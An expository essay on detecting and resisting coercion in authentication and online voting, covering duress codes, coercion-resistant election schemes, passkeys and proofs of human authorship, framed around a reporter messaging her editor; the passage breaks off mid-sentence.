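The last parameter is whether the coercer is trying to find out which password is real ("screening") or the user is trying to prove it to him ("signalling"). Signalling matters when the user is a willing seller, for example of a vote. If panic passwords exist, the buyer cannot be sure that the vote will count.

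| Setting | What the coercer wants | How long he can stay | Suggested scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office alarm | No silent alarm at all | Any length of time | Two passwords |
| Cash machine | At least one withdrawal of unmarked notes | A short time | Two passwords and a lock |
| Online election | At least one vote that counts | Days or weeks | A huge number of panic passwords |

### Two passwords

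Home and office alarms already use the simplest scheme, a second code that opens the door but also calls the police. For example, an employee whose normal code is 4271 might signal duress by swapping the last two digits and typing 4217. Even an intruder who knows this rule can't tell from watching her whether 4217 is her normal code or the duress version of 4271.

Making the victim enter the other code as well would not help the intruder, because one of the two is bound to set off the alarm and he can't cancel it afterwards. His best option is to make her reveal both codes and choose one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. Clark and Hengartner think a 50% risk of arrest would deter most intruders.

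The scheme fails at a cash machine that gives marked notes in response to the panic code. The robber doesn't mind receiving some marked notes as long as he also gets real ones, so he makes the victim withdraw money with each code. One of the withdrawals must give real notes, and he can work out which later.

Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account when someone enters two different valid codes within a set period. Suppose the period and the lock both last two hours. The victim enters 4217 at 22:00 and receives marked notes. At 22:05 the robber makes her enter 4271, and the account locks until 00:05, by which time he has to be gone. If she had entered 4271 first, 4217 would also have locked the account, so he can't tell from the lock which code was real.

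If a bank locked the account as soon as it received the panic code, the robber could force the victim to use the real code by threatening to hurt her if the account locked. The improved scheme has a similar weakness if he knows that she withdrew money for herself half an hour earlier. She must have used the real code then, so any code that now locks the account must be the panic one. He can also still pick one of her two codes at random and be right half the time.

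Banks have not adopted duress PINs. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission noted that no cash machine had ever used them and concluded that they were unlikely to deter enough crime to justify the cost.

### More panic passwords than a coercer can exhaust

Locking an account doesn't work well in an online election. An employer or partner may be able to watch the voter for weeks, and could stop her from voting by repeatedly making her lock her account. If she had a fixed number of panic passwords, he could make her use them one after another until only the real one remained.

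The voter could instead treat every password except the real one as a panic password. But if she mistyped the real one while voting freely, the system would silently discard her vote. Some US government agencies reportedly combine a password with a PIN, so that the right password with a wrong PIN signals duress. Mistyping the PIN causes the same problem, and a coercer who sees the password has only the PIN left to guess.

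Clark and Hengartner's alternative, called 5-Dictionary, uses three categories:

1. The real password is a sequence of five dictionary words, such as "copper lantern goose valley thumb".
2. Any other five dictionary words are a panic password.
3. Anything else, such as "copper lantrn goose valley thumb", produces an ordinary error message.

The standard Unix dictionary has about 25,000 words, so there are 25,000⁵, or roughly 2⁷³, possible five-word passwords, which gives up to 73 bits of security. The voter can make up new panic passwords for as long as the coercer keeps asking, and she has to remember only one password and one rule.

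Some typing errors would still get through. If she typed "moose" for "goose", the system would accept her vote and then discard it. Clark and Hengartner expect the scheme to catch many typing errors, but say this needs testing with real data.

If a coercer chooses at random from a list of *k* panic passwords and the real one, he gets the real one with probability

1 / (*k* + 1)

A coercer who picks at random from a list of the real password and one panic password has a 50% chance of choosing the real one. With four panic passwords his chance is 20%, and with nine it is 10%. If he needs only one genuine login, he can improve his chances by trying several passwords. Trying three from a list of ten gives him a 30% chance, unless the system locks him out first. If he has to avoid every alarm, he can't do this, because at least one of any two passwords on the list will trigger an alarm.

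The formula assumes that the real password is on the list. Under the two-password scheme, the coercer can insist on this because he knows that exactly two codes work. With 5-Dictionary, the voter could list ten panic passwords and leave out the real one, and all ten would appear to work. The coercer could still frighten her into revealing the real password, but he could not check whether she had.

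Letting users reset their passwords undermines all these schemes, because a coercer can force a user to reset her password and then choose the new one himself. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner therefore want people to set and change their passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion.

Designers are still proposing panic passwords for ordinary online accounts. *ARMOR* (2026), a design for protecting stored passwords, suggests that a server could keep a second, "duress" version of an account's secret that would log the user in normally while raising a silent alarm. The paper presents this as a possible extension and does not evaluate it.

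### Duress codes in a chat

The same reasoning applies to a conversation. Suppose the reporter and her editor agree that "marzipan" means she is free and "nougat" means someone is forcing her. A coercer who knows that there are two words can make her reveal both and then pick one himself, so he has a 50% chance of avoiding the alarm.

An editor has one advantage over a cash machine, which treats each withdrawal separately. Once he has heard "nougat", he can distrust everything that follows, even if the reporter is then made to use "marzipan". But if "marzipan" comes first, he may already have sent the source's phone number by the time he hears "nougat".

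He could prevent this by always waiting until the next day to send a source's number, whichever word he hears. Like the lock on the bank account, the delay would not depend on the code and so would reveal nothing about it. If he answered "marzipan" at once and delayed only after "nougat", the coercer could soon learn to recognise the warning.

Sending a false number would be riskier, because the coercer could phone it. Servers that supply false data in response to a panic password have a similar problem, because the coercer can log in with different passwords and compare the results. Clark and Hengartner discuss this problem but offer no general solution.

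The reporter and editor also have to choose between a word that raises an alarm and a mark whose absence raises one. An alarm word works only if the reporter gets the chance to use it. The American naval officer Jeremiah Denton managed to send an alarm during the Vietnam War by blinking "TORTURE" in Morse code while his captors filmed him for propaganda. A text chat has no second channel like his blinking, so the coercer can read everything the editor will see.

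SOE's checks worked the other way round. Agents had to include them in every message they sent freely, and if captured, they only had to leave them out to signal duress.

| Situation | Alarm word | Mark in every free message |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor writes from a stolen account | No warning | Warning, unless he copies the mark |
| Coercer watches the reporter write | Warning, if she can work the word in | Warning, if she can leave the mark out |
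| AI takes over after one forced message | No warning, unless she used the word in time | Warning, unless the AI copies the mark |
| Reporter is free but makes a mistake | False alarm if she uses the word by accident | False alarm if she forgets the mark |

The mark covers more situations, but it probably causes more false alarms. Suppose the reporter sends 30 messages a week and forgets the mark in 2% of them. The editor would see a false alarm about once every 12 days. If her lapses were unrelated, she would forget the mark in two consecutive messages only about once every 19 months. He could therefore wait for a second omission before acting if the message is routine, but he should act after one if it contains a dangerous request.

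If the recipient wants another message to compare, he can ask the sender something harmless, such as when her train leaves. He must not tell her that she forgot the mark, which is what London told its captured operators.

### When an AI has read the archive

A fixed mark offers little protection against an AI that has access to the reporter's past messages. If she always misspells the third word when she is free, a model trained to reproduce her replies may learn to misspell it too, even if the person running it doesn't know what the misspelling means. The Germans might have been able to find Lauwers's check in a similar way. They had intercepted his earlier messages, and once they had his code, they could presumably have decoded them and looked for the repeated error.

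Changing the mark from day to day helps only if the archive doesn't reveal the rule. Suppose the reporter calculates a digit from the date, using one of a million possible rules, and works it into each message by mentioning a time or a price. Each wrong rule has a one in ten chance of fitting any particular message. After six messages, only about one wrong rule would still fit, and after nine, probably none would. An archive usually contains hundreds of messages, so an AI that knew what kind of rule to look for could find the right one. A much longer secret would prevent this, but people can't do that sort of cryptography in their heads.

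The mark therefore has to depend on something that no earlier message contains. The reporter and editor could agree on a list of words in person and use each word once, in order. The archive would contain the used words but no clue to the next one. However, she would have to memorise the list or carry it, and a coercer might find a written copy.

They could also apply the idea behind 5-Dictionary to shared memories. Suppose they have lunch before she leaves and agree never to write about it. They also agree on how to interpret her answers to questions about it:

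1. The true answer means she is free.
2. Any plausible false answer means someone is forcing her.
3. "I can't remember" means nothing, and the editor should ask a different question.

Later, when the editor receives a request for a source's phone number, he asks what she ordered. The true answer is lentil soup. If a coercer is watching, she writes "the risotto", which the coercer cannot check. If the coercer makes her suggest ten dishes and picks one himself, he has a one in ten chance of picking the soup, or no chance if she leaves it off the list.

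An AI impostor would probably also set off the alarm, because it would have to guess the dish. The editor might not know whether he was dealing with an impostor or a frightened reporter, but he would know not to send the number.

Each question works only once, so every dangerous request needs a new one. An honest mistake about the lunch would look like a warning. The pair should leave their phones outside, because a recording of the conversation would make the method useless. Clark and Hengartner called for user studies of panic passwords, and such studies are even more necessary for a version that relies on memory and quick lying.

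### Codes that erase data

Some phones and apps have a duress code that destroys data. *Session* (Jefferys, Shishmarev and Harman, 2020) describes one for the encrypted messaging app of the same name. If a user enters it instead of their normal PIN, the app deletes its data from the phone, so that there appears never to have been any. The app sends no warning to anyone.

Erasing the messages could keep an impostor from using them to imitate the reporter, although copies may remain on her editor's phone. But it doesn't help the editor judge her next message, because he doesn't know she has entered the code.

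The app's design also lets a trusted friend send a prearranged secret that makes the user's phone destroy its message database. An editor who received a duress word could use this to protect the reporter's other contacts. But the coercer might realise that she had sent a warning if he saw her messages disappear straight after she wrote to the editor.

Specter, in *On Deniability and Duress* (2017), argues for duress codes on ordinary phones, using the example of a journalist leaving a country after covering war crimes there. If a guard demands the password and the journalist gives a false one, the phone stays locked, so the guard knows it was false. Specter suggests that using the wrong finger on the fingerprint sensor could make the phone require a password, reset it completely, or unlock it while deleting selected data. Specter also wants every phone to have such features, because unusual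 security software could make a guard suspicious.

A complete reset is hard to hide. In January 2025, for example, border officers at Atlanta's airport demanded the passcode to the activist Samuel Tunick's phone. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Protester targeted by DOJ over phone wiping duress passcode*, Tunick's lawyers say that officers threatened to seize the phone if he refused. The phone used GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android with a duress PIN. When an officer entered the code Tunick had supplied, the screen went blank and the phone appeared to restart.

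Prosecutors have charged Tunick with destroying property to prevent its seizure, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. NC Criminal Law's *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone* (2026) says that supplying such a code probably counts as an "action" under the law, even though the officer typed it in. In *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN*, Remillard (2026) disagrees with the prosecution, arguing that the PIN makes the phone's encrypted data unrecoverable but does not wipe it, and that the law protects the government's custody of property. Prosecutors were still pursuing the case in late September 2026.

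GrapheneOS's duress PIN wipes a device so that its data can't be recovered, even by someone who later obtains the real passcode. Slashdot's *GrapheneOS Defends Data-Wiping Function That Blocked US Border Search* quotes the developers' warning that wiping a device under duress can have "physical or legal consequences" for the user. The developers add that the phone's ordinary protections don't depend on this feature.

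### Measuring stress

Another approach tries to detect coercion without relying on the victim to report it. *Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) proposed a login system based on music that gives the user chills. The user first listens to a one-minute extract while a headset records brain waves and a watch records heart rate. To log in later, they listen again and the system compares the new readings with the old ones. The researchers expected the stress of coercion to distort the readings, so the system would refuse a user who was under threat.

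They tested the system on five students and reported an accuracy of 91.76%, or 78 correct decisions out of 85. All five genuine attempts passed, but so did seven of the 80 attempts that compared one student's readings with another's. The overall accuracy is not very informative, because 80 of the 85 attempts should have failed and a system that rejected every attempt would have scored 94%.

None of the students was coerced. Wolotsky and colleagues explain that threatening them would have been unethical, so they relied on earlier research into stress. When students listened to music other than the piece they had registered, their readings still passed in 10 of 15 attempts. The system often failed to detect the change in music, so it may not detect stress reliably either.

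Even a perfect measure of stress could not establish whether someone was being coerced. A reporter may be under stress because she has a deadline, has just witnessed an accident or urgently needs help. Someone whose partner has controlled them for years may feel no more stress than usual while following orders. A coercer could also wait until the reporter had calmed down.

Refusing the login is also dangerous, because the coercer sees the refusal and may punish her. A silent alert to the editor would be safer, but he still wouldn't know why she was under stress. He could respond by asking one of their agreed questions, which would let her report that she was being coerced.

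## Systems in which a forced act does not count

A duress code only works if the recipient notices it and responds well, which SOE's Dutch section failed to do. Designers of online voting systems have tried to remove the need for anyone to detect coercion. They reason that if a forced vote never counts and the coercer can't tell, he has little reason to force anyone.

### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

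A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. Coercion resistance is a stronger property, which means that a voter can disobey a coercer without him being able to tell, even if he demands her secret keys or orders her not to vote.

Suppose a reporter's union elects its chair online. A coercer wants candidate A to win, but the reporter prefers B. In a receipt-free system, she can vote for B and tell him she voted for A. However, he could order her not to vote and then check the list of people who did. He could also demand her voting key, test it and vote in her place. In a coercion-resistant system, she could give him a fake key that seems to work and later use the real one to vote for B.

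In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2013), Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson pointed out these gaps in receipt-free systems and proposed a scheme to close them. They first published the scheme in 2002. They define coercion resistance using a game in which a secret coin toss decides what the voter does. Either she gives the coercer her real key and doesn't vote, or she gives him a fake one and votes as she likes. He can use the key and study everything the election publishes, then must guess which she did.

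The totals alone may give the coercer a clue, so the definition compares him with one who sees only the totals. If the totals would let him guess correctly 55% of the time, seeing the rest of the system must not noticeably raise his success rate.

### How the count discards fake votes

In the scheme, a credential is a long random string that entitles its holder to vote. An election works as follows:

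1. The registrar checks that the reporter is eligible and gives her a credential through a channel that the coercer cannot observe. The registrar also publishes an encrypted copy beside her name on the voter roll.
2. To vote, her computer encrypts her choice and her credential, and adds zero-knowledge proofs that the ballot is in the correct form. It posts the ballot anonymously on a public board.
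3. If a coercer demands her credential, she makes up another random string and gives him that. If he asks again, she repeats the same one. Ballots cast with it look like any others.
4. After voting closes, the officials compare the encrypted credentials in pairs, using a test that reveals only whether two are the same. They keep one ballot per credential.
5. Several servers shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots, so that nobody can match them to the ones on the board. They do the same to the voter roll.
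6. The officials compare the shuffled credentials with the shuffled roll, discard every ballot that has no match, and decrypt the votes on the rest.

Anyone can see how many ballots the officials discarded in the last step, but not which ones. If they discarded 12, the coercer can't tell whether his was among them. But if he knew that nobody else had used a fake credential, a single discarded ballot would expose the reporter. Juels and his co-authors therefore rely on other people, or the officials, to post some invalid ballots too.

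They also exclude write-in candidates, because a coercer could order the reporter to vote for a meaningless string of letters and look for it in the results. If he knows that every other member will vote for A, a single vote for B must be hers, and no voting system that publishes its totals can hide that from him.

The scheme assumes that the coercer does not watch the voter all the time. If he stays beside her until voting closes, she can still give him a fake credential so that he gains no vote, but she never gets to cast her own vote with the real one.

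Later researchers found weaknesses in the count. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the procedure for removing ballots may leak information to coercers. Comparing ballots in pairs is also slow, because a million ballots make about 500 billion pairs.

### Getting a real credential without being able to prove it

Fake credentials make registration the most delicate part of an election. The voter has to know which credential is real; otherwise a dishonest registrar could give her a fake one and keep the real one. But she must not be able to prove to a coercer which one is real.

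Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a solution that uses paper, a printer and a privacy booth. The reporter shows an official her identification and receives a ticket, then enters the booth alone. It contains a kiosk and a pile of envelopes, each with a random code printed on it. To create her real credential:

1. She scans the ticket.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a first code on a receipt.
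3. She picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans its code.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes to complete the receipt, and she puts it in the envelope.

To make a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. She can make several fakes, and marks the envelopes to tell them apart.

The order matters because each receipt contains a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is real, and the proof is convincing only if the kiosk prints the first code before it sees the envelope. A simpler proof shows why. Suppose the kiosk has to prove that it knows the secret number *x* behind a public number *y* = *g*^*x*. It commits to a number *t*, receives a random challenge *c*, and has to answer with a number *r* such that

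*g*^*r* = *t* × *y*^*c*

A kiosk can answer any challenge if it has *x*. Without *x*, it will almost certainly fail unless it receives *c* before committing to *t*. In that case, it can choose any *r* and calculate a matching *t* = *g*^*r* / *y*^*c*. The finished numbers pass the same test either way, so they don't show whether *t* or *c* came first.

In TRIP, the first code on the receipt is the commitment and the envelope supplies the challenge. The reporter knows which credential is real because she saw the kiosk print that code before she chose an envelope. Nothing on the paper shows this order.

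She needs privacy at this stage because a coercer who watched would see which credential took four steps. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial of the process with 150 people, explains that an ordinary voting booth hides the voter's choice, while the booth where she makes her credentials hides how many she made and which is real. If a coercer orders her to bring him three fakes and the real one, she can make a fourth fake and give him that in place of the real one. Election officials therefore must not fix the number of credentials a voter makes.

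If a coercer might search a voter as she leaves the booth, the TRIP paper suggests letting her delegate her real vote while inside, for example to a political party, and walk out with only fake credentials. The paper also acknowledges that coerced voters have to trust the registrar not to help the coercer. Other voters can check the process without that trust.

The kiosk's part of registration took less than 20 seconds in tests, even on cheap hardware. TRIP is part of a voting system called Votegral, which would take about 25 hours to count a million people's votes. Merino, Colombo and their co-authors estimate that Civitas, an earlier system based on pairwise comparison, would take 1,768 years. They also suggest combining TRIP with in-person events that issue personhood credentials, so that online groups could check that members are real and free to vote as they wish.

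### Why every scheme needs a secret or a private moment

No improvement in cameras or cryptography could remove the need for something hidden from the coercer. Suppose he knows everything the reporter knows, including her arrangements with her editor, and sees everything she sends. He can work out what she would write if she were free, make her write exactly that, and check that she has done so. The editor then receives the same messages from a free reporter as from a forced one:

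*P*(messages | forced) = *P*(messages | free)

Any test the editor applies must therefore give the same results for free and forced messages. A test that accepts 95% of free messages also accepts 95% of forced ones. If he thought there was a 1% chance of coercion before reading the messages, he should still think so afterwards.

The reporter can give the recipient evidence only if she has a secret that the coercer cannot verify or a moment when he is not observing her. The secret could be what she ate at an unrecorded lunch or the fact that a credential is fake. A phone call from a hotel bathroom would be an unobserved moment.

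The argument applies only to evidence that comes from the reporter. A receptionist who saw two strangers lead her out of the hotel could give the editor information that the editor could not get from her messages. Most coercers also know far less than the one in the argument, so the editor's position is rarely this bad. But anyone who claims that a scheme detects coercion should be able to say what they assume the coercer will not know or see.

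### What the Loki analysis proves

Some voting systems rely mainly on the voter having a moment when the coercer isn't watching. In Estonia, people can vote online more than once, and a later vote replaces an earlier one. A voter can therefore obey a coercer and vote again after the coercer leaves. The coercer can prevent this by forcing her to vote just before the deadline, or by keeping her identity card until then.

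In 2024 Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a voting protocol meant to work no matter when the voter has a moment of privacy, without requiring her to keep a secret credential. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots. When she votes freely, she includes an encrypted list of the positions of her earlier free ballots, which a trusted server checks. If someone forces her to vote, she gives a wrong list and the server disregards the ballot. The server adds dummy ballots to disguise her voting pattern. After each ballot, it also adds a fresh encryption of her last free vote, so the final entry always contains the vote she wanted.

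However, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* that a coercer may be able to guess the list. If a record contains two ballots and the voter has cast at most one of them, the coercer can try all three possibilities, which are that the voter cast neither, the first or the second.

Most real voters' lists would be this easy to guess. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95% of online voters voted only once. If Loki's server added dummy ballots in the same pattern, as its designers recommend, a coercer would have at least a 27% chance of success with time for one ballot, 54% with two and 81% with three. After a successful guess, the voter's list would be out of date, so the server would disregard her later attempts to vote freely.

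Qiao and his co-authors also found that a coercer could sometimes confirm that a voter had obeyed an order not to vote. The server adds at least one dummy ballot to every record, so if a record contains only one ballot (apart from its re-encryption), that ballot must be the dummy and the voter cast none.

They then proved a more general result about systems with these features:

- Each ballot carries a signal, which may be empty, and the authorities use it to judge whether the voter was free.
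- The last valid ballot counts.
- A voter's first honest signal always works, and honestly made ballots pass the public check of the result.
- One voter's signals do not affect how the authorities judge another's.

The theorem applies to such a system if voters and authorities have not agreed on any secrets beforehand, the private moment can come at any time, and voters have a realistic chance of voting in each of the first two time slots. A coercer then has a non-negligible chance of defeating a voter who used her private moment to vote as she wanted. "Non-negligible" is a technical term meaning that this chance, unlike the chance of guessing a key, does not shrink to practically nothing as cryptographic keys get longer.

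Suppose the reporter and her editor have agreed on nothing in advance, and he gets a message from her account telling him to trust only future messages that include the word "harbour". He can't tell whether the reporter or a coercer chose the word. If he lets a later message change it, a coercer can replace the reporter's word. If he doesn't, a coercer who writes first can lock her out. The proof similarly divides voting systems into two kinds. Where a later ballot easily overrides an earlier signal, the coercer votes last. Where it doesn't, he votes first.

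The theorem doesn't mean that a coercer always wins or that an agreed secret is enough by itself. It also doesn't apply to systems that guarantee voters a private moment at the end of voting. Qiao and his co-authors believe its conditions cover all known voting protocols designed to resist coercion, but a future system could count ballots differently.

Their repaired version, CR-Loki, gives each voter a random credential at registration and adds a ballot to every record in every time slot. It requires an unobserved registration, at least one private moment during voting and a server that does not help the coercer. The agreed secret lets the voter use that private moment whenever it comes, but does not replace it.

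### Why a chat is harder than an election

The reporter and her editor can copy some of this. They can agree on a secret before she leaves, and she can give a coercer a false one that looks just as real. But the editor will find it much harder to discard a forced request without the coercer noticing.

An election combines many votes into one result, so a discarded vote is hard to notice. In a chat, the reporter's request isn't combined with anyone else's, and the coercer can read the editor's reply on her phone. If he made her ask for a source's phone number and it doesn't arrive, he knows the request failed and may blame her.

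The editor therefore has to treat free and forced requests alike for as long as the coercer can punish her. Several ordinary office rules could help, but unlike the voting schemes, they have no security proofs.

### Delays

A delay gives the reporter time to get away from the coercer. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) describes a system where people can either vote or pass their vote to someone they trust, and every choice stays encrypted until a fixed time. A coerced voter can obey, then submit a different choice when she is alone. The coercer cannot tell whether she changed her choice until that time, when the choices become public so that anyone can check the count.

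Like a duress code, an editor's rule of always waiting a day before sending a source's number gives a reporter a chance to undo a forced request. If, hypothetically, half of the coercers still in control of their victims lost that control every six hours, only one in 16 would still have it after 24 hours. A reporter who had escaped could cancel the request from a borrowed phone, using a code word to prove who she was.

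The delay also has drawbacks. A reporter who is not being coerced has to wait even if her story is urgent, and a coercer who knows the rule has a reason to hold a reporter longer. He will also find out that the forced act did not count when the day ends and no number arrives, so the delay protects her only if she is safe by then.

### A second approver

The editor could also require someone else's approval. Similarly, in the scheme of Juels and his co-authors, a majority of the counting officials must cooperate to decrypt a vote, so a coercer who controls only a minority learns nothing from them.

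A second editor who reads the same messages adds little protection against coercion, because the messages look the same to both editors. The approver needs information the first editor lacks, or an independent reason to refuse. Here the best approver is probably the source, who might know that the reporter already has the number, or that the two of them had agreed to meet only in person. The editor could pass on the request and let the source decide whether to contact the reporter.

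This doesn't make the source safe, because a coercer could use the reporter to arrange a meeting. But the coercer would have to deceive another person, and the editor would not have revealed anything.

### Limits on what one message can do

A newspaper could decide that no message, however convincing, will make an editor send a source's phone number. This rule comes closest to the voting schemes, because a forced request fails just as a free one does. The editor doesn't have to judge whether the reporter is being coerced, and his refusal doesn't suggest to whoever is coercing her that she has warned him.

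The reporter could accept such a limit before her trip, much as a TRIP voter can delegate her vote in the booth and leave with only fake credentials. She would then travel without the number and with no way to get it.

The rule deters a coercer only if he knows about it and believes it. If he thinks the reporter could get the number by trying harder, he may hurt her. A published policy would be more believable than her word. Limits are also useful only for requests that the newspaper can reasonably refuse every time. That excludes requests for emergency money, but the newspaper could cap the amount that one message can release.

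### A plausible reply

The editor has to reply whichever rule he follows. "I don't have it here, I'll ask the desk tomorrow" sounds harmless, but, as with delays, he must sometimes use it when he has received no duress code too.

Stalling on only some ordinary requests isn't enough to hide a warning. Suppose a coercer thinks it equally likely that the reporter obeyed him and that she slipped in a warning. If the editor always stalls after a warning and also stalls on 20% of ordinary requests, a stalling reply should raise the coercer's estimate of the chance that she sent a warning from 50% to 83%. If the editor stalls on every request for a source's number, the estimate stays at 50%.

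He has to send the same first reply every time, even when he knows that the reporter is safe and the delay is a nuisance. Otherwise, a coercer who searches their old messages will see that he usually sends the number within minutes.

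## Does a passed check cover the messages that follow?

Most services check people once and then trust them for a while. If the reporter logs in with her fingerprint at 9:00 and writes to her editor at 9:20, she is probably still the one holding the phone. People who accept a check at login, or at the start of a call, argue that one check is enough, since phones rarely change hands within minutes and nobody wants to prove who they are before every message. Others want separate proof for each message, including Gharib and colleagues, whose A-Tag system requires a new motion check for every signature.

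Situation 4 shows what can go wrong with a single check. At 9:00 a coercer makes the reporter log in. At 9:01 he connects an AI to her open account and takes her away from the phone. At 9:20 the AI asks the editor for a source's phone number. The login record is accurate, because she was there at 9:00, but the editor has to judge the 9:20 message. By then she is absent and not free, and she has neither written nor approved the message. Many services log people out after a period of inactivity, but an AI can keep the session active.

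Video calls have the same problem. World promotes its business tools as providing "human continuity", which SecurityBrief explains as linking online activity to a human World has verified, not merely to a phone or login. In Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, a World product manager describes the company's face check on Zoom as "real-time proof of presence". That description fits the moment when someone passes the check, but the resulting badge lasts 24 hours by default. According to World's press release on Business Wire, the check analyses only the video, so it doesn't show that the voice on the call belongs to the face.

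### What a passkey login proves

A passkey is a private key on a phone, computer or security key that replaces a password. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, describes a login that works roughly like this:

1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. The reporter's device asks her for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
3. The device signs the challenge together with the website's address and a set of flags, which are single bits that record what it checked.
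4. The website checks the signature against her public key. It then typically gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so that she doesn't have to log in again.

One of the flags records user presence, usually shown by a touch, and another records user verification, such as by a PIN or a fingerprint.

Even the second flag doesn't identify one particular human. W3C warns that several people may have enrolled their fingerprints on the same device or may know the same PIN. Two verified logins with one passkey are supposed to come from the same "user", but the first could come from the reporter and the second from a coercer who knows her PIN. The flag is also only the device's own report. To judge whether to believe it, a website has to examine the device's attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device it is. By default, websites ask for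 verification where possible but don't require it.

The signature covers only the login, not what the reporter writes afterwards. For later messages, the website relies on the cookie, which shows only that this browser logged in earlier.

A service could ask for the passkey again before each message and include a hash of the message in the challenge. The standard allows signatures on specific transactions, such as a purchase. But according to W3C, the device receives only a hash of the data from the browser and doesn't otherwise use its contents. Malicious software could therefore show the reporter one message and have her device sign another, a problem Schneier described in 2000. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but a touch can't show that she did either.

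### A new proof for every message

A-Tag works on any file, including a short text message. When someone first sets up the app, it runs a motion check, creates a private key in the phone's secure chip and registers the matching public key with a server. The server keeps a log of which keys are valid and which have been cancelled. To tag a message:

1. The app computes a hash of the message.
2. It reads the phone's motion sensors for one second and decides whether a living person is holding the phone. If not, it stops.
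3. The secure chip adds one to a counter, then signs the hash together with the counter and an identifier for this installation of the app.
4. The recipient's software hashes the message it received, compares the result with the signed hash, checks the signature and asks the server whether the key is still valid.

Nobody can move the tag to a different message, because changing even one letter changes the hash. Tagging took 1.12 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro and 1.29 seconds on a Pixel 6, nearly all of it spent reading the sensors. A reporter who sent 30 messages a day would spend less than 40 seconds a day tagging them.

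In situation 4, an AI using her account from another computer couldn't tag its messages. But the motion check accepts any living hand, so a coercer with her phone could hold it himself. He would have to do this for every message, and the app allows at most ten requests a minute, which is still 600 an hour. A-Tag therefore makes running thousands of accounts a lot of work, but it hardly slows down someone who wants to send a single message to an editor.

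| Who is behind the message | Passkey at login only | Passkey for every message | A-Tag for every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using her open session remotely | Passes | Fails unless someone approves on her device | Fails unless someone holds her phone |
| Coercer with her unlocked phone | Passes | Passes with her PIN, or with a touch if the service asks only for presence | Passes |
| Reporter sending text that an AI wrote | Passes | Passes | Passes |
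| Reporter with a coercer beside her | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### How far to trust the tag

The false acceptance rates that Gharib and colleagues cite for the motion check come from an anonymous preprint. All three A-Tag authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the motion check, so an independent test would be valuable. Their own experiments measured how fast the system runs and whether it can recognise compressed or cropped photographs, but didn't test whether the motion check resists attack.

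A machine making ten attempts a minute could make 14,400 in a day, and at the rate of 0.00015 on Android phones, about two would succeed. This assumes that its attempts work as often as those in the test, and a device built to imitate the tremor of a hand might do better. The iPhone test found zero errors in 40,000 attempts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 13,000.

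The recipient has to trust several parts of the system:

- the app's control software and motion check, which an attacker must not be able to alter or bypass
- the secure chip, which must keep the private key and sign only when the app asks
- the connection to the motion sensors, because software that could feed in false readings would defeat the check
- the server, which reports whether a key is still valid.

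The control software is probably the weakest of these. Gharib and colleagues state that the app, not the chip, makes sure that a person is present before each signature, although one of their proofs assumes that the chip does this. If malicious software took over the app, the chip could not detect whether anyone had passed the motion check.

Even a valid tag doesn't show who held the phone, whether that person read the message, or whether a human wrote it. Gharib and colleagues add that it also doesn't show when the phone signed the message.

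The editor can partly make up for two of these gaps. He could note the identifier of the reporter's app before she leaves and check that later tags contain the same one. That would show that the tags came from her phone, but not that she was the one using it. The tags also don't record the time, so a message tagged on Monday would still pass on Friday. If he sends her a new random number to include in her message, he will know that the phone signed the message after he sent the number.

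### Proving that someone composed the text

*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* concluded that typing rhythm can show that a person typed a text but not that the person composed it. Its author, David Condrey of the company Writerslogic, has since proposed looking at the whole writing process, including how the writer revises. In Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, software on the writer's computer records their typing and creates a checkpoint every 30 seconds. Each checkpoint comes with a zero-knowledge proof of three main things:

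- The typing falls within the normal range for humans.
- The computer has completed a calculation that takes a minimum amount of time, even for someone with many computers, so nobody can fake an hour of writing in a minute.
- Each checkpoint follows on from the last one and belongs to this text.

The recipient learns whether each checkpoint passed but doesn't see the typing data or the drafts. A pass shows that some human composed the text but, as with A-Tag, doesn't identify the person. The writer has to add an ordinary signature for that.

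A person who retypes an AI's text will usually pass the first of these tests, because a human did the typing. To catch this, Condrey adds a test of how much the writer revises. People composing text scored 0.23 on his measure, and people copying it scored 0.02. At the threshold he chose, the test rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of retyped texts. Some of the rejected writers may be copying out their own handwritten drafts. Part of this test is outside the private proof, so the writer has to disclose some statistics about their edits.

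The evidence behind the two error rates is uncertain. Condrey says they come from academic writing by 143 students, but in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* he says the same collection has only ten writers. If ten is correct, the error rates could easily be far off. He also simulated the attacks instead of asking people to carry them out. He acknowledges that someone who writes part of a text and pastes in the rest can escape detection.

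An editor can learn almost nothing about a chat message from these figures. Suppose the reporter writes, "Can you send me Anna's number? I'm meeting her at six tonight." At an average typing speed of 52 words a minute, she would finish those 12 words in about 14 seconds, before the first checkpoint. She might also revise nothing, which would make her look like someone copying. Condrey's other paper claims high statistical power for texts of more than 1,500 words, or about 125 messages of this length. It also lists touchscreens, dictation and writing in a second language as unsolved problems, and all three may well apply to a reporter abroad.

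Short messages also lose the protection that comes from having many checkpoints. Condrey found that the basic system would almost always accept a forger who knew its rules, so he proposed two further tests of the typing data. With these added, simulated forgers passed a single checkpoint 67% to 74% of the time. The most successful type would have the following chances of passing every checkpoint:

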